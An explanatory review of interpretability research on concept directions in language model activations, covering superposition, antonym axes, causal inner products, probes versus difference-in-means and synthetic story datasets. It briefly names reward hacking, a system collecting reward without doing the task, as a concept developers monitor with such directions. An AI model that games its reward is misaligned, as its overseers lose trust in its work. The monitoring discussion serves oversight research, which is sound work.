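# Interpretable concept directions in language model activations and the role of human-chosen anchors

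## What a concept direction is and what counts as an anchor

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers use as a scale for a concept people can name, such as politeness, danger or the French language. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly researchers take the concept to be present. They use these directions to monitor what a model is processing and to change what it writes. The idea came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman", and it has spread quickly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the name of the underlying hypothesis in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

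A person often defines a concept direction by picking words or texts that show the concept and others that show its opposite, and then names the resulting direction after the concept. The direction may not represent that concept, and much of the disagreement in the field is about whether it does.

### Activations, dot products and projections

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer uses the vector at a token position to compute an adjustment, then adds the adjustment to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the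 final position into probabilities for the next token.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examines two Llama models whose activations have 3,072 and 8,192 entries, but the arithmetic is the same with three. For an activation h = (2, 1, 2) and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0. Because u has length 1, this number is also the projection of h on u, which is how far h extends along that direction. The projection serves as the reading on that axis. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Here h has length 3, so the cosine is 0.67. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling h raises the projection to 4.0 and leaves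 the cosine at 0.67.

A reading of 2.0 on a concept direction can be interpreted only by comparing it with the readings of other texts, because it has no unit and its zero point depends on where the researcher puts the origin.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that a model keeps a concept along a line. The claim that models do so is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work takes up. Each feature (a direction treated as one unit of what the model represents) has its own vector w, and an activation is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

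h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A model may still need many nonlinear steps to recognise a feature such as sarcasm, and only the map from the feature to the activation is linear. Elhage and colleagues expected this format because neural networks consist largely of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas another format would take several layers to unpack.

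It is less clear how much of a model the formula covers. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two claims that are often conflated: the weak claim that some of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong claim that all of them are, so that everything the model represents is a sum of directions. Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong claim speculative, because finding many features that are directions is poor evidence that no other kinds exist. Smith also identified a further assumption behind both claims, that a person can understand what each direction means in isolation. But a model could use a direction to keep a counter for some internal loop, and no label drawn from the text would fit that direction.

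Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. How much such a counterexample weakens the strong form depends on its wording. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong form covers "all or the vast majority" of features, so a handful of exceptions cannot refute it.

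The weak form, by contrast, cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore ask that every claim specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts used to test it. Their best example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a labelled concept from activations, to tell black stones from white ones, but their accuracy was only 62–75%. When the researchers changed only the labels, to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. A probe may therefore do poorly because a person chose the wrong categories, even when the model has the information.

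### Neurons, distributed coding and superposition

An attempt to label individual neurons, which would be simpler than using directions, had limited success. In a transformer, a neuron is one intermediate entry in the feed-forward part of a layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews the attempt, which covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron based on texts that strongly activated it. A language model then predicted the neuron's activity from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Only about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. Poor descriptions or poor predictions may explain some of the low scores, but many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to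 several unrelated things.

A neuron can respond to several features for a harmless reason. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special status, because one could apply an invertible linear map to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically.

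The older neuroscience terms for such arrangements are local coding, in which a single unit represents a concept, and distributed coding, in which a pattern over many units does and each unit also helps represent other concepts. The standard example of local coding is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the idea began as a joke, and that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

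Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The rotated pair above is distributed without any superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a case of superposition without distributed coding, in which one neuron represents several features that no other neuron represents.

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so three features in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Suppose features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If a text contains A at strength 1 and neither of the others, the activation has a reading of 1 on A's axis and −0.5 on the axes of B and C. The −0.5 readings are interference, the part of a reading that comes from other active features. A researcher who had labelled B's axis "formal" would conclude that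 the text was rather informal, when it had nothing to do with formality.

A later layer can remove the negative readings by setting them to zero, an operation known as a ReLU, which leaves exactly 1, 0 and 0. This fails when features occur together. If A and B both have strength 1, each reads only 0.5. If all three have equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish a text with all three features from a text with none. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions instead of two, so an enormous number of directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, and any one overlap can be much smaller than 0.5.

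### Reading a concept and steering with it

Projection reads a concept from a model's activations. Steering changes the activations by adding the concept's direction to them while the model generates text. Adding 3u to the activation h from the earlier example gives (3.8, 3.4, 2) and raises the reading on u from 2.0 to 5.0. This increase follows from arithmetic, but the effect on the model's text has to be tested by experiment.

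Lee and colleagues split the hypothesis into a claim about formation and a claim about use. A successful probe supports the claim about formation, because it shows that a linear readout can recover the information at that layer. It does not show that later layers use the information. To test that, a researcher has to intervene on the activation and see whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Even if it does, the added vector may have changed other things too.

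The best vector for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representation vectors, along which a model stores features, from probe vectors, which recover their values, and uses "cat" and "happy" as examples. Suppose the model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A happy text with no cat in it could then have a dot product of 0.6 with the cat direction, which is a false positive. The probe vector (1, −0.75) avoids this because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. But steering with it would add about 1.56 units of "cat" and remove about 0.94 units of "happy", because the probe vector is the sum of those amounts of the two stored directions.

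In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch formally connect measuring a concept with intervening on it, but the connection depends on a special choice of inner product. Lee and colleagues object that the theory covers only a model's last layer, while experimenters tend to find the best probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. So for most practical work, we can't assume that a direction good for measuring a concept is also good for intervening on it, or vice versa.

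### Three uses of the word "anchor"

An anchor is a word, text or labelled example that a person picks to fix an axis, a coordinate or the position of a concept. It can fail differently in each of these uses.

Pairs of opposite words can define the two ends of an axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible, for each axis. They computed a vector for each word by averaging the model's activations over four short prompts about it. They then subtracted each negative word's vector from its partner's and averaged the ten differences. Researchers can also use whole texts instead of words, subtracting the average activation on texts that show a concept's contrast from the average on texts that show the concept. This method, called difference in means, is probably the most common.

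Here the anchors determine what the axis measures, so a careless choice can make it measure something unintended. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, built a toxicity axis from toxic online comments on one side and news items on the other. Their subtraction captures toxicity, but presumably also whatever else distinguishes online comments from news items. They knew of this risk, and when they trained a classifier to sort prompts among ten axes, they gave it only positive examples so that it could not exploit the origin of the negative ones. This protects the classifier but does not change the direction.

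Kim and Han use "anchor" differently, to mean one of a set of reference prompts that serve as coordinates. They ran the same 300 prompts from the HELM benchmark collection through models from five families. After subtracting the prompts' average activation, they described any activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 300 prompt activations. Every description has 300 numbers, so it can be compared across models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. These anchors don't name concepts, and the directions for "toxicity" and "refusal" still come from contrasting texts. A badly chosen set of prompts would distort the descriptions but wouldn't mislabel a concept.

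Labelled examples can also tie a concept to a chosen direction during training. For example, a developer might assign toxicity to the first coordinate before training, mark some examples as toxic, and add a penalty to the training objective when their activations stray from that coordinate. This changes the model, unlike antonym pairs and reference prompts, which leave a finished model unchanged. The developer then knows where the concept should be, but the label still depends on the examples, and the penalty alone does not stop the model from also representing the concept elsewhere.

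### Five views and where they part

Researchers hold five views on where directions should come from. Some want people to choose the words or texts, so that the direction measures something people already want to know. Others would start from features the model already uses, typically found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. People name the entries afterwards. A third group prefers to measure activations against fixed reference points, such as a standard set of prompts or the model's own vocabulary. Some developers would impose the directions during training because they distrust any search for them afterwards. Sceptics such as Smith doubt that directions are the right thing to look for, because many concepts may be circles, larger subspaces or patterns of computation with no explicit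 representation.

The views differ on three points. The first is whether superposition and distributed coding add only a little noise to an axis, which a careful researcher can ignore, or enough interference to make a reading on "formal" reflect something else. The second is how well each kind of direction detects its concept in new texts and how well it steers the model. The third is whether the same axes appear when researchers derive them again with different anchors, a new training run or another model. If they do not, the label describes the procedure at least as much as it describes the model.

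## Axes drawn between opposite words

The simplest anchor is a pair of opposite words. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between such pairs, including warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, a method known as the semantic differential. Ratings on different scales were often correlated. For example, people who call a thing soft tend to call it kind as well, and they tend to rate strong things as big. Osgood's group could reproduce most of the ratings from three factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

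Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) review this tradition in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* and note that the same three factors emerged in a wide variety of countries and cultures. So a scale with two named ends can measure something stable in people, but thirty such scales overlap in what they measure. Both findings recur in language models.

### Lines between word vectors

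Algorithms build word vectors by tracking which words occur near each other in billions of words of text. They give nearby vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. If the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" can represent a relation, the difference between the vectors for two opposites might represent a scale.

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A single distance between two word vectors cannot represent both facts, but the animals' positions on two lines might, with one line drawn from "small" to "big" and the other from "safe" to "dangerous". Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*.

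One pair of words makes a fragile anchor, since "big" has uses that have nothing to do with size (a big mistake, a big brother). Grand and colleagues therefore chose three words for each end, took all nine differences and averaged them. The average of all nine equals the mean of one end minus the mean of the other:

size = (large + big + huge)/3 − (small + little + tiny)/3

An axis between two opposite words is the single-word version of the difference in means that researchers compute over whole texts. A word's score on the axis is the dot product of its vector with the axis vector.

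Grand and colleagues tried 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or professions by location (indoors or outdoors). For each combination, 25 people rated the items, usually 50 of them, on sliders whose ends had the same words as the axis. No human ratings were used to build the axes. The median correlation between the axis readings and the ratings was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and nearly half of the combinations exceeded 0.5. They also checked whether the ratings and the axis gave the same order for every pair of items. The median agreement was 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

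The results varied widely around that median. Sorting first names by gender gave a correlation of 0.94, but sorting cities by cost gave −0.15. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures well, because when Grand and colleagues split the raters for each combination into two halves, the median correlation between the halves was 0.94. Gender and danger worked in every category they tried, but intelligence worked in only some, even though its anchor words stayed the same. An axis can therefore match its label for some categories and not others, and we cannot tell from the anchor words alone which categories those are.

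Both ends of the axis were necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected words on the average of "large", "big" and "huge" without subtracting anything, the median correlation dropped to 0.06. Presumably the vector for "big" mostly encodes what it shares with "small", since people use both words in much the same sentences, and subtracting cancels the shared part. The choice of synonyms also mattered. Each of the nine lines for a feature had an average cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. These lines were much closer to each other than lines for different features, which had a cosine of 0.095, but two people who each picked a single pair of opposites could still get noticeably different axes.

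To check whether the method could only distinguish extremes, such as whales from mice, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 combinations that had passed their significance tests. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. People also agreed less about the remaining items, and the correlation fell no more than this loss of agreement would predict.

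### Opposites inside language models

Most of these results come from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. A large language model has something similar at its entrance, an embedding matrix that holds one vector for each token before any layer has processed the text. Kozlowski and colleagues drew axes in the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models, with ten pairs of antonyms for each axis. They divided each difference by its length before averaging, so that no single pair could dominate:

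axis = (1/10) Σ (pⱼ − nⱼ) / ‖pⱼ − nⱼ‖

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the vectors of the two words in pair j, such as "kind" and "cruel". They compared the readings with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on a modern version of Osgood's scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. After dropping words that the models split into several tokens, and scales that were redundant or too noisy, they had 301 words and 28 scales. The correlations between readings and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

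The method worked at least as well in the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared 360 words on 32 scales with the same survey, using layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one. Their axis is the average of the ten differences, without the division by length.

The weakest correlation was above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8. The smaller model did slightly better than the larger one, and two Qwen models gave similar results. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the layers after preliminary trials, so the figures come from layers where the method works well, which may not be typical.

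Twenty words, with no training or labelled data, are enough to produce a ranking of hundreds of other words that resembles people's own. This is about the best evidence that a person can define an axis with a few words.

But a high correlation with one scale does not show that an axis measures that scale in particular. Suppose people's ratings of beauty and goodness correlate at 0.8, and an axis labelled "beautiful–ugly" measures only goodness. It could still correlate with ratings of beauty at up to 0.8. Ruling this out would require showing that the beauty axis predicts ratings of beauty better than the goodness axis does, or that it places things that are beautiful but bad towards its "beautiful" end. Such tests matter more when the axes overlap more.

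### How far the axes overlap

In the embedding matrix of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others overlapped more, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, which is large for vectors with so many entries. When people's ratings on two scales tended to rise together, the two axes tended to point the same way. Across all pairs of scales, the cosines correlated with the survey results at 0.76. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a similar correspondence in the middle layers.

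Principal components analysis summarises the overlap by finding the direction that accounts for the most variation among the axes, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the 32 axes were all at right angles to one another, any three components would account for 3/32 of the variation, or about 9%. In the middle layers, the first three accounted for more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. When Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed the readings of the 360 words instead of the axes, the first three components accounted for over 70%. This is a weaker test of overlap, because words that are both good and soft would produce correlated readings even on perpendicular axes.

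Osgood's factors reappear only in part. The first component is clearly evaluation in both the survey and the models. In the Gemma embeddings, though, the second component runs from "plain" to "spicy", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy because it does not fit potency well. In the middle layers, the first three components together span nearly the same space as the three from the survey, but the second and third do not match their survey counterparts individually. A researcher who followed Osgood and labelled a model's second component "potency" would probably be mislabelling it.

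### Spillover

When two axes are not perpendicular, moving a word along one changes its reading on the other. Suppose good–bad points along (1, 0, 0) and soft–hard along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A word at (0.5, 1, 0.25) has a reading of 0.5 on good–bad and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5 on soft–hard. Moving the word one unit towards "good", to (1.5, 1, 0.25), raises its good–bad reading to 1.5 and also raises its soft–hard reading by 0.6, the cosine, to 1.1.

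We could avoid the side effect by stepping along (1, 0, −0.75) instead, which adds 1 to good–bad and nothing to soft–hard. But this step is longer, and it lowers the third coordinate, which we had no reason to change. Making the word better without making it softer also may or may not be what we meant by "better".

To test whether a model's answers follow this arithmetic, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked models questions such as "Do you associate 'piano' more with soft or hard?" and recorded the probability of each answer. They then added another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations at the positions of the word "piano", scaled to one third of the activation's length. They did not add it at the final position, where the model produces its answer, so it could influence the answer only by changing how later computation treated the word.

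The answers shifted roughly as expected from the cosines between the axes. Making a word more "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft, and this spillover was larger when the two axes were closer. In the earlier study, Kozlowski and colleagues had moved the words' vectors in the embedding matrix, and spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes in the smallest Gemma model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed far less spillover than the 3-billion-parameter one, but only because steering had less effect on it overall, with the intended effects also roughly ten times weaker.

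These experiments establish that the overlap affects behaviour, but not where it comes from. The model may represent beauty and goodness in directions that are not perpendicular. The overlap may instead come from the anchors, because "ugly" is an unkind word in ordinary English and any list of words for ugliness will also convey badness. The axes would then overlap even if the model had a direction for beauty alone that no list of antonyms had picked out. A third possible source is the crowding of unrelated features into too few dimensions, but overlap of that kind should not follow human associations so closely.

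### Why the output leaves the angles open

All of this relies on cosines and dot products, and Park, Choe and Veitch doubted that the ordinary ones mean anything. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, started from the last step of the computation. There the model has one vector λ for the context and one vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores each word by the dot product of the two. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

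P(word | context) ∝ exp(λ · γ)

Every dot product in this formula is between a context vector and a word vector. The cosine between two antonym axes is instead computed from dot products between word vectors, which the model never takes at this step.

The directions a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) in the word space are at right angles. Their dot products with the context vector (4, 1) are 5 and 3. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the context becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 5 and 3, so the model gives every word the same probability as before, whatever the text. But the cosine between the two directions has risen from 0 to 0.6. Any invertible linear map of the word vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged if we transform the context vectors to compensate. Since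 training rewards the model only for its probabilities, it doesn't directly favour one version over another.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by whether they survive such changes. The difference between two opposite words survives because, after the stretch, it is still the difference between the same two words. A cosine can change, so using one requires a reason to fix one geometry. A researcher can therefore draw an axis from "small" to "big" without an inner product, but needs one to measure how far "horse" lies along that axis or how close the axis is to another.

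Yao and colleagues add that the freedom depends on which part of the model one reads. Attention layers select earlier tokens by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor leaves the model's output unchanged but can change the cosine between two queries. This doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there. The theory of Park and colleagues covers only the last layer, so it applies only by analogy to the middle layers that Kozlowski and Boutyline used.

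The argument shows only that the training objective does not determine the angles in a trained model. The angles may still be meaningful, because the starting values of the weights or the method of training may favour some arrangements. If the angles were arbitrary, a correlation of 0.76 with a survey of human associations would be very hard to explain.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues base their choice of geometry on how concepts relate in meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Male–female and English–French are separable because a word's gender and language can change independently, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because a word cannot switch to French and to Russian at once. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are at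 right angles.

To compute such a product they assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. That assumption narrows the choice without settling it. Park and colleagues had no principle for picking among the remaining products and took the simplest:

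⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. Dividing by it undoes the kind of stretch described above. Suppose the original word vectors had a variance of 1 in both coordinates and no correlation between them. After the stretch the variances are 4 and 1, and the new product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 2 × 2/4 + 1 × (−1)/1 = 0, so the two vectors are again at right angles. Rescaling all the word vectors so that they spread equally in every direction, called whitening, and then taking the ordinary dot product gives the same result.

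Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "actor" and "actress". For 26 of them, the differences within the pairs pointed in a common direction much more than random differences did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Most separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal product and, to the researchers' surprise, under the ordinary one too. The case for the causal product is stronger in Gemma-2B, where it reflected the concepts' meanings and the ordinary product did not.

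The steering results are more persuasive than the angles. Park and colleagues transformed the male–female direction with the same matrix and added it to the context vector for "Long live the". As they increased the strength, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalisation, stayed about the same. Kozlowski and Boutyline did not get such an isolated change from their axes. But Park and colleagues intervened at the last step of the model, on concepts that show up in a choice between two single tokens. It is unclear how to define honesty or flattery that way.

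*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questions whether right angles after whitening are evidence of anything. It applies the whitening procedure from a follow-up study by the same group to emotions and to made-up categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The made-up categories came out nearly perpendicular, as did categories in a model with random, untrained word vectors. Joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, though as opposites they ought to point in opposing directions. These results are to be expected in high dimensions, where even random directions are usually close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2's word vectors, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

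A reader commented on the post that the plots may have been uninformative from the start, because they place words on axes built from those same words. Even so, near-perpendicularity is weak evidence that the causal product has captured separability. Park and colleagues still found some overlap between related concepts, such as English–French and French–Spanish, but part of that overlap may come from how the axes were built, since both contain the average position of French words.

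### Overlap as noise or as meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues think the overlap is worth keeping. They draw on the 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that a network which stores related things in overlapping patterns will automatically generalise from one to the other. If good things do tend to be soft, it makes sense for a model to apply what it learns about good things to soft ones.

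They tested this by whitening the Gemma embeddings before drawing their antonym axes. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which would lower a correlation of 0.50 to 0.40. They conclude that the overlap faithfully reflected meaning and that whitening removed some of it.

The drop in agreement is evidence against whitening by default, but some of it may come from added noise rather than lost meaning. Whitening magnifies the directions in which word vectors vary least, and an axis estimated from twenty words is likely to be noisy there. One could test this by whitening only partly, or by building the axes from many more pairs and seeing whether the gap closes.

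Park and colleagues aimed to separate concepts, not to match human ratings. People's ratings of goodness and softness are correlated, so a geometry that separates the two will tend to agree with those ratings less, even if it separates them perfectly. Putting separable concepts at right angles helps when changing "king" to "queen" without altering anything else, but a researcher studying what a model associates with "army" would want to keep the associations this removes. The choice is harder for monitoring. If a developer monitors a model along an axis from "safe" to "dangerous", the ordinary geometry will shift the readings somewhat towards "dangerous" for texts that are merely unpleasant, because "dangerous" also has a negative meaning. The developer can subtract the good–bad axis, as in the worked example, but must first think of it and of every other scale on which the chosen words differ.

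## Directions taken from contrasting texts and trained probes

Many concepts that developers want to monitor have no good list of antonyms, including reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the intended task. People can still recognise texts that show reward hacking, so they can collect these along with texts that show honest effort, and derive a direction from the model's activations on the two sets. Whole texts specify a concept in more detail than single words do, but they also include more unintended content.

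### From texts to a direction

A researcher starts with two sets of texts that ideally differ only in the concept. Any other difference between the sets can also affect the direction, such as the difference between online comments and news items in Kim and Han's toxicity axis. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the texts, for example by writing both texts in a pair about the same people in the same situation.

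The model then processes every text while the researcher records its activations at a chosen layer and set of token positions. Some researchers read only the last token before the model's answer, while others average over all the tokens. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured the effect of layer and token position in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Near the first layer, the reading at a token correlated at 0.36 with whether the word at that position was typical of the concept. By layer 22, it correlated at 0.44 with the words that came before. Middle layers therefore suit concepts that a whole passage expresses. At layer 22, punctuation marks also gave clearer readings than nouns and verbs, presumably because the model gathers information about the preceding clause there.

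The researcher then computes a direction. The simplest method is to take the difference between the mean activations of the two sets; another is to train a linear probe to tell the sets apart and use its weights. To test the direction, the researcher projects the activations of new texts onto it and often reports the AUROC, the probability that a random text showing the concept scores higher than a random text showing its contrast. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The new texts should not be used to choose the layer, because that would make the result look better than it is.

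### Concept activation vectors

Probes predate large language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers to find out what information each layer made available. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used such a classifier to define a direction for a named concept. To study the concept "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell the network's activations for the two sets apart. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

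To test a concept's influence, the analyst also computes how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activation moves slightly along the vector. Researchers used this test to find, for example, that an image classifier associated the concept "female" with the class "apron".

### Why a probe and a difference in means disagree

Both methods start from the same two sets of activations, but they can give quite different directions. Suppose an activation has two entries. Texts that show the concept average 1 higher in the first entry and no higher in the second, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Within each set, both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both also respond to the length of the text. If this noise is bell-shaped, the best linear classifier multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the noise covariance Σ:

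w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8)

The classifier's direction w, scaled to (1, −0.8), is about 39 degrees away from the difference in means, (1, 0). The second entry carries no information about the concept on its own, but it shares much of the first entry's noise, and subtracting 0.8 times the second entry cancels that shared part. The means of the two sets are 1 apart along both directions, but the standard deviation is 1 along (1, 0) and 0.6 along w, where the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. With equal numbers of texts in each set, the classifier sorts about 80% of them correctly and the difference in means about 69%.

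Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this effect in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so both get weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

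They call the classifier's vector a filter, because it extracts a signal, and the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data a pattern. To get the pattern a from a filter w, one multiplies by the covariance of the data, Σₓ:

a ∝ Σₓw

In the example above, this turns (1, −0.8) back into a multiple of (1, 0). For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the difference in means, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) points out for concept activation vectors. A filter and a pattern point in the same direction when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in real activations.

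The classifier's direction is therefore suited to detecting the concept, while the difference in means is suited to describing how the model encodes it. The difference in means is also the more natural choice for steering, which is how the earlier example used the stored "cat" direction.

The advantage in detection depends on the noise staying the same. If the correlation in new texts were −0.8, subtracting the second entry would add noise, and the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 62%, while that of the difference in means would stay at 69%. The covariance is also hard to estimate, because for activations with 4,096 entries it contains more than 8 million separate numbers, and a researcher may have only a few hundred texts. Most probes therefore include a penalty on large weights. In logistic regression with balanced sets, this penalty pulls the result towards the difference in means.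 A standard probe is also not always the best detector. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, obtained better classifiers by fitting a linear map from subjects to objects, such as from cities to their countries, and inverting it.

### Two million stories

Difference in means requires matched texts for every concept, and collecting them by hand had limited researchers to a few concepts at a time. Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write the texts instead. They prepared short descriptions of 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, chosen for their relevance to AI safety and ranging from compassion and cruelty to correct code and bugs. Two language models then wrote stories for every pair in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations for each combination. This produced 1,000 stories per pole (each end of a pair)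 and 2,072,000 in total, for about $500. The stories for the two poles of a pair shared the same characters and premise in each situation.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They averaged each story's activations over all but the first 50 tokens and took the difference in means for each pair.

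Two earlier papers also used generated text. *Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) automatically produced prompts that elicit opposite character traits. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) extracted emotion vectors from synthetic stories, measuring each emotion against the average of all the others.

Scherbakov and colleagues object to using that average as the contrast. Suppose a model placed emotions by pleasantness and energy, with calm at (1, −1), excited at (1, 1) and gloomy at (−1, −1). Calm minus excited is (0, −2), and calm minus gloomy is (2, 0). Both axes have "calm" at one end, yet they are at right angles. Contrasting calm with an average over many emotions, most of them unpleasant, would give an axis that mainly measures pleasantness, and adding emotions to the list would change that axis. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore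 define a direction by a pair of concepts, so the label "calm" is incomplete without the other end. The pair can still be poorly chosen. For example, a direction from honesty to lying may not detect someone who misleads by staying silent.

### How many stories a direction needs

In three of the models, a few stories were enough to classify new stories well, but a consistent direction required far more. With 8 stories per pole, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors from separate samples had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC reached 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine 0.91 to 0.93. Two vectors from separate halves of the full 1,000 stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

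Sampling error accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose each vector is the true direction plus random noise whose squared length is inversely proportional to the number of stories, n. The cosine between two such vectors is then about 1/(1 + r/n), where r measures how noisy single stories are. A cosine of 0.43 at 8 stories gives r ≈ 10.6, which predicts a cosine of 0.92 at 128. The halves agreed even better than this formula predicts, probably because they kept matched stories together, whereas the smaller samples drew the two poles independently. Subtracting matched stories cancels the characters and premises they share.

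The noise barely affects classification because most of it lies along dimensions that hardly matter for sorting the stories. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a vector points in the right direction. The same problem appeared when Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors from one generator's stories and tested them on the other's. The median AUROC was at least 0.993, but the vectors from the two generators had a median cosine of only about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. Each vector came from 500 stories per pole, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Part of each vector's direction must reflect how its generator writes about the concept.

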